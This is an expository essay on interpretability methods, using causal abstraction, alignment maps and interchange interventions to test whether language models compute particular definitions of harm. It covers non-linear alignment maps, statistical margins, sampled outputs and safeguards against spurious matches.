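Distributed alignment search rotates a network's activations before swapping coordinates, and a rotation is a linear operation. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, four researchers ask what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They prove that any algorithm is then an abstraction of any network, for all swaps of values that come from real inputs, under five assumptions:

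1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
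5. The network already gives the algorithm's answer on every ordinary input.

The researchers consider these assumptions reasonable. They prove that, ignoring rounding, the second almost surely holds for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, when the weights are still random.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Because the inputs are countable, only countably many activation patterns ever occur at a layer. The map re-encodes these patterns so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole pattern. The value of any variable can then be determined from the one coordinate assigned to it. A swap mixes coordinates from different inputs, and the mixture determines the algorithm's output. The map translates each mixture into an activation pattern that never occurs naturally and that makes the network produce the same output. Enough such patterns exist because there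 are only countably many mixtures, while uncountably many patterns lead to each output.

The map therefore already contains the answer to every swap. If the algorithm is a BCH harm model and a swap puts a patient's default into a story about a waiter, the map supplies activations that make the network output "harmful". The network can produce this output without ever comparing anyone's well-being with a default.

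The fifth assumption still prevents any map from exactly matching a network that labels a story "harmless" to a harm model that labels the same story "harmful". But rival definitions can agree on every label, as the BCH and RBT definitions can when the modeller matches their defaults. An unrestricted map could then match the same network to both, although only one of them searches through contingencies.

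### High scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. The researchers therefore trained flexible maps, using reversible neural networks, and compared them with rotations. They began with the earlier task of judging whether two pairs of objects are alike. With rotations, accuracy for two candidate algorithms dropped substantially at the third layer of a small network, which seemed to show where the network stored the algorithms' variables. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so this pattern disappeared. The most flexible map also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

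The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each sentence introduces two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two largest models learned the task, but flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. On the largest model, rotations came close to 100% only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

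Untrained networks don't meet the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover these results. The results probably occurred because the maps learned the task themselves.

Flexible maps did not always succeed, however. For a third algorithm in the object task, which stores the first object, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their reversible network was too small. In the language task, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The researchers describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and overfitting shows up on new data such as these names.

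Some researchers call the choice of map between the network and the high-level model a dilemma. Restricting the map to linear functions assumes that networks store information linearly, but without a restriction a match means very little. Researchers who train probes faced a similar trade-off between complexity and accuracy, and never settled it.

### A reply based on prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They compare it with older objections by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that loose definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to run a program. Geiger, Harding and Icard keep a loose definition anyway, because we can learn how to control the network from a match under any map. But they deny that every match explains the network's behaviour, since a good explanation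 should also let us predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training.

Their example is a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If she does this by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with arrows pointing up or down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. For networks, they cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict behaviour on altered tasks, such as a question about prices with the currency changed to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

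Geiger and colleagues also discuss three conditions for part of a network to *represent* a property: it must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for the task, and the representation must be capable of being wrong. Swaps provide evidence about the first two conditions, but the third is difficult to apply to harm. Suppose a network follows a harm model almost everywhere, but treats waiters in Paris as though they expected an American tip. It may have the wrong default for Paris, or it may be correctly following a different model in which Parisian waiters are owed that tip. The second model fits better, and a modeller can always improve the fit by turning each failure into an exception. Geiger and colleagues observe that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate model, perhaps because it is simpler. We can check a network's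 answers about months of the year against a calendar, but before we can call an answer about harm a mistake, someone has to defend a default.

The reply is right to ask whether a match predicts anything new, and the failure on unfamiliar names supports raising that question. But Geiger and colleagues overstate how hard the flexible maps are to find. They write that the required interventions "could not even be learned", which was true of only one of the three algorithms in the object task. Researchers therefore can't rely on the difficulty of finding these maps to prevent spurious matches.

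They also leave open which maps to allow, and expect the answer to vary between systems and tasks. One argument for linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily read information stored linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although there are examples in small recurrent networks. Linear maps therefore seem a sensible starting point for testing models of harm, provided every rival model gets the same kind of map.

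### What accuracy on the tested pairs leaves out

Restricting the map leaves some difficulties, because accuracy still compares only outputs, and only on the pairs tested. Chang and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't establish an exact abstraction. They add that an alignment specifies how to make a swap, but not how to translate activations into values of the high-level variable. A researcher might therefore move a patient's default into another story without learning what number the network assigns to it.

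Verdicts of "harmful" or "harmless" do not determine numbers such as the default utility. If every outcome in the stories has a utility of 0, 0.5 or 1, a BCH model with a default of 0.6 makes the same predictions as one with a default of 1. In both models, 0 and 0.5 fall below the default and 1 is at or above it, so the test could not distinguish them even at 100% accuracy.

Three papers from 2026 offer ways to learn more from a test. Li and colleagues sort inputs by where the high-level model holds. They link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. In Llama-3.1-8B, they examined a subspace that was supposed to store the language spoken in a city. Its accuracy was 14.3% overall but about 98% within groups of mostly English-speaking or mostly Spanish-speaking cities.

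The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English" and so would succeed even at a location that stored nothing about language. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. A harm researcher could find the same thing when testing on a group of American waiters, who all share a default.

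The work on the small logic network is more encouraging, because it ruled out the formula "(A or C) and (B or C)" even though that formula always gives the same answer as "(A and B) or C". Telling apart harm definitions that agree on every label is the same kind of problem.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats accuracy as an estimate of an average over a stated population of inputs and swaps. In the simplest case, the margin of error for n randomly drawn pairs is √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 512 pairs, the number in each calendar test, and δ = 0.05, the margin is 6 percentage points. Other versions of this margin remain valid even if the researcher stops early based on the results so far.

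The choice of population can matter far more than this margin. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a compressed version of it. The two agreed in 98.4% of cases when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. For harm, a guarantee about pairs of restaurant stories would not apply to pairs of medical stories. Asiaee also cautions that the method can't show whether the high-level model captures the network's real causal structure.

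*Programmable Semantic Interventions* measures more than the network's top answer. The researcher lists candidate answers, then records the total probability the network gives them and how it divides that total among them. Suppose the list is "harmful" and "harmless", and a network gives them 30% and 10%, with the rest going to replies such as "it depends". The listed answers then get 40% of the probability, and "harmful" gets three quarters of that. A score based only on whether "harmful" is more probable than "harmless" would not show that most of the probability went to replies that chose neither.

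In the paper's experiments, subspaces trained for both localisation and control produced the requested answer in 94.8% of held-out cases. This figure measures control over the output, but according to the paper, a subspace can change an answer through a pathway unrelated to the variable it is supposed to contain.

### Language models that sample their answers

A harm model produces one verdict for each swap, but a language model usually assigns probabilities to possible next words and draws one at random. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) argues for treating a language model as a causal model in which the prompt determines only the probabilities of the outputs. The BCH definition, by contrast, uses deterministic models.

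Suppose a language model answers "harmful" half the time to each of two wordings of the same story. It has just answered "harmful" to the first wording. Would it have answered "harmless" if it had been given the second instead?

- In a nondeterministic model, the probability is 50%. Beckers proves that for any changed prompt, we can simply run the language model on the new prompt.
- In a deterministic model, a hidden variable settles each random draw. If this variable always gives the two wordings opposite answers, the probability is 100%. If it always gives them the same answer, the probability is zero.

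The language model's behaviour is the same in all three cases. Drug trials leave a similar gap about individual patients.

Beckers's proof covers changes to the prompt, not to activations, but sampling also affects activation swaps. Suppose a harm model predicts "harmful", and after the swap the network gives that word a probability of 60%. A researcher who takes the most probable word, as in the calendar experiment, will always record a match, while one who samples a word will record a match 60% of the time. Both figures are correct, but a user of the network would still get the opposite verdict in up to four out of ten conversations.

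To predict these probabilities, a harm model would need a rule that turns a loss into a chance of answering "harmful", and that rule would add another free parameter. Sampling probably matters even more when a network writes out its reasoning first, because each sampled word becomes part of the input for the next.

### Three ways to obtain a match

A modeller testing a definition of harm can adjust the default, the variables and the alignment map. Any of these adjustments can make the high-level model match a network that doesn't compute harm the way the model does.

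The default is the easiest modelling choice to exploit. If another action would have led to a better outcome, a modeller who chooses the default separately for each story can get either label from either definition by changing the default utility or the default action. Four of the five stories used earlier to compare harm models meet this condition, so either definition can produce all 16 combinations of labels for those four.

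The choice of variables can also change a label. In the driverless car example, a modeller who already knows the network's answer could include or omit the variable for hitting the stationary vehicle to make the label match that answer.

The theorem requires the network and the algorithm to agree on ordinary inputs, and adjusting the default and the variables can produce that agreement. A sufficiently flexible alignment map can then make them agree under the swaps as well.

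### Safeguards for a harm test

The most important safeguard is to fix the free parameters before looking at the network's answers. The researcher should write down the utilities, the options, the rule for the default, the variables that contingencies may hold fixed, the kind of alignment map and the score that counts as a pass. People who haven't seen the network's answers could supply the defaults, for example by saying what a waiter in each story could reasonably expect. The researcher should also publish any exception added later, with the scores before and after it.

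Tests of rival harm models should use the same pairs and the same kind of map. A BCH model should outperform both an RBT model and a model in which every bad outcome counts as harmful. The study of fourteen language models found components that affect both moral and non-moral judgments, so the rivals should also include a general good-or-bad model. The most useful pairs are those for which the rivals make different predictions.

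Asiaee recommends estimating the difference between two models directly from shared pairs, because the difference often varies less than the two separate scores. A researcher who tries many models also needs a wider margin of error. If she tests 20 rules for the default and reports the best, a simple correction divides δ by 20, which widens the margin from 6 to 8 percentage points with 512 pairs.

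An untrained copy of the network is a useful control. If the same search gets a similar score on random weights, the score probably comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned. A network built to compute a known harm model would be a second control.

Held-out stories should differ in kind from those used to fit the map. Chang and colleagues use separate sets of pairs for fitting, for choosing settings and for the final test. In a harm test, the first set might contain stories about restaurants and hospitals, the second stories about birthday gifts, and the third stories about broken promises and river rescues. Randomly dividing similar restaurant stories would be a much weaker check, as the failure on new names suggests.

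A harm model should also predict the network's answers to new stories when nothing is swapped. Suppose a story mentions that every restaurant in an American town has abolished tipping and raised wages. A network whose default depends on what waiters expect should stop classifying an unpaid tip there as harmful, but one that has only memorised that American waiters get tips probably won't.

### Computing a definition and being right about harm

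A harm model that passed all these checks would give good evidence that the network computes a particular definition, at least for similar stories. It would not show that the definition is right about harm. For example, a developer could train a network on labels generated by the BCH formula, and the network might then pass every test for BCH. It would be applying the definition correctly, including its implausible verdict that an officer can harm a man by not ordering that he be shot.

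A failed test wouldn't refute a definition either. A network might classify harm by bad outcomes alone because its training stories seldom required more.

Networks trained on human labels could provide some evidence about how people use the word "harm". If such a network learned to use the variables in the BCH definition without ever seeing the definition, and applied them successfully to new kinds of story, those variables would probably summarize the annotators' judgments well. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that both people and neural networks tend to learn compact solutions. However, the annotators might have been judging blame instead of harm, or might share a mistake about causation.

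Even a perfect summary of their judgments would leave some disputes open, such as the one over the missed tumour. An interchange intervention could show whether a network makes the family's comparison or the hospital's, but a court would still need a reason to prefer one comparison over the other.
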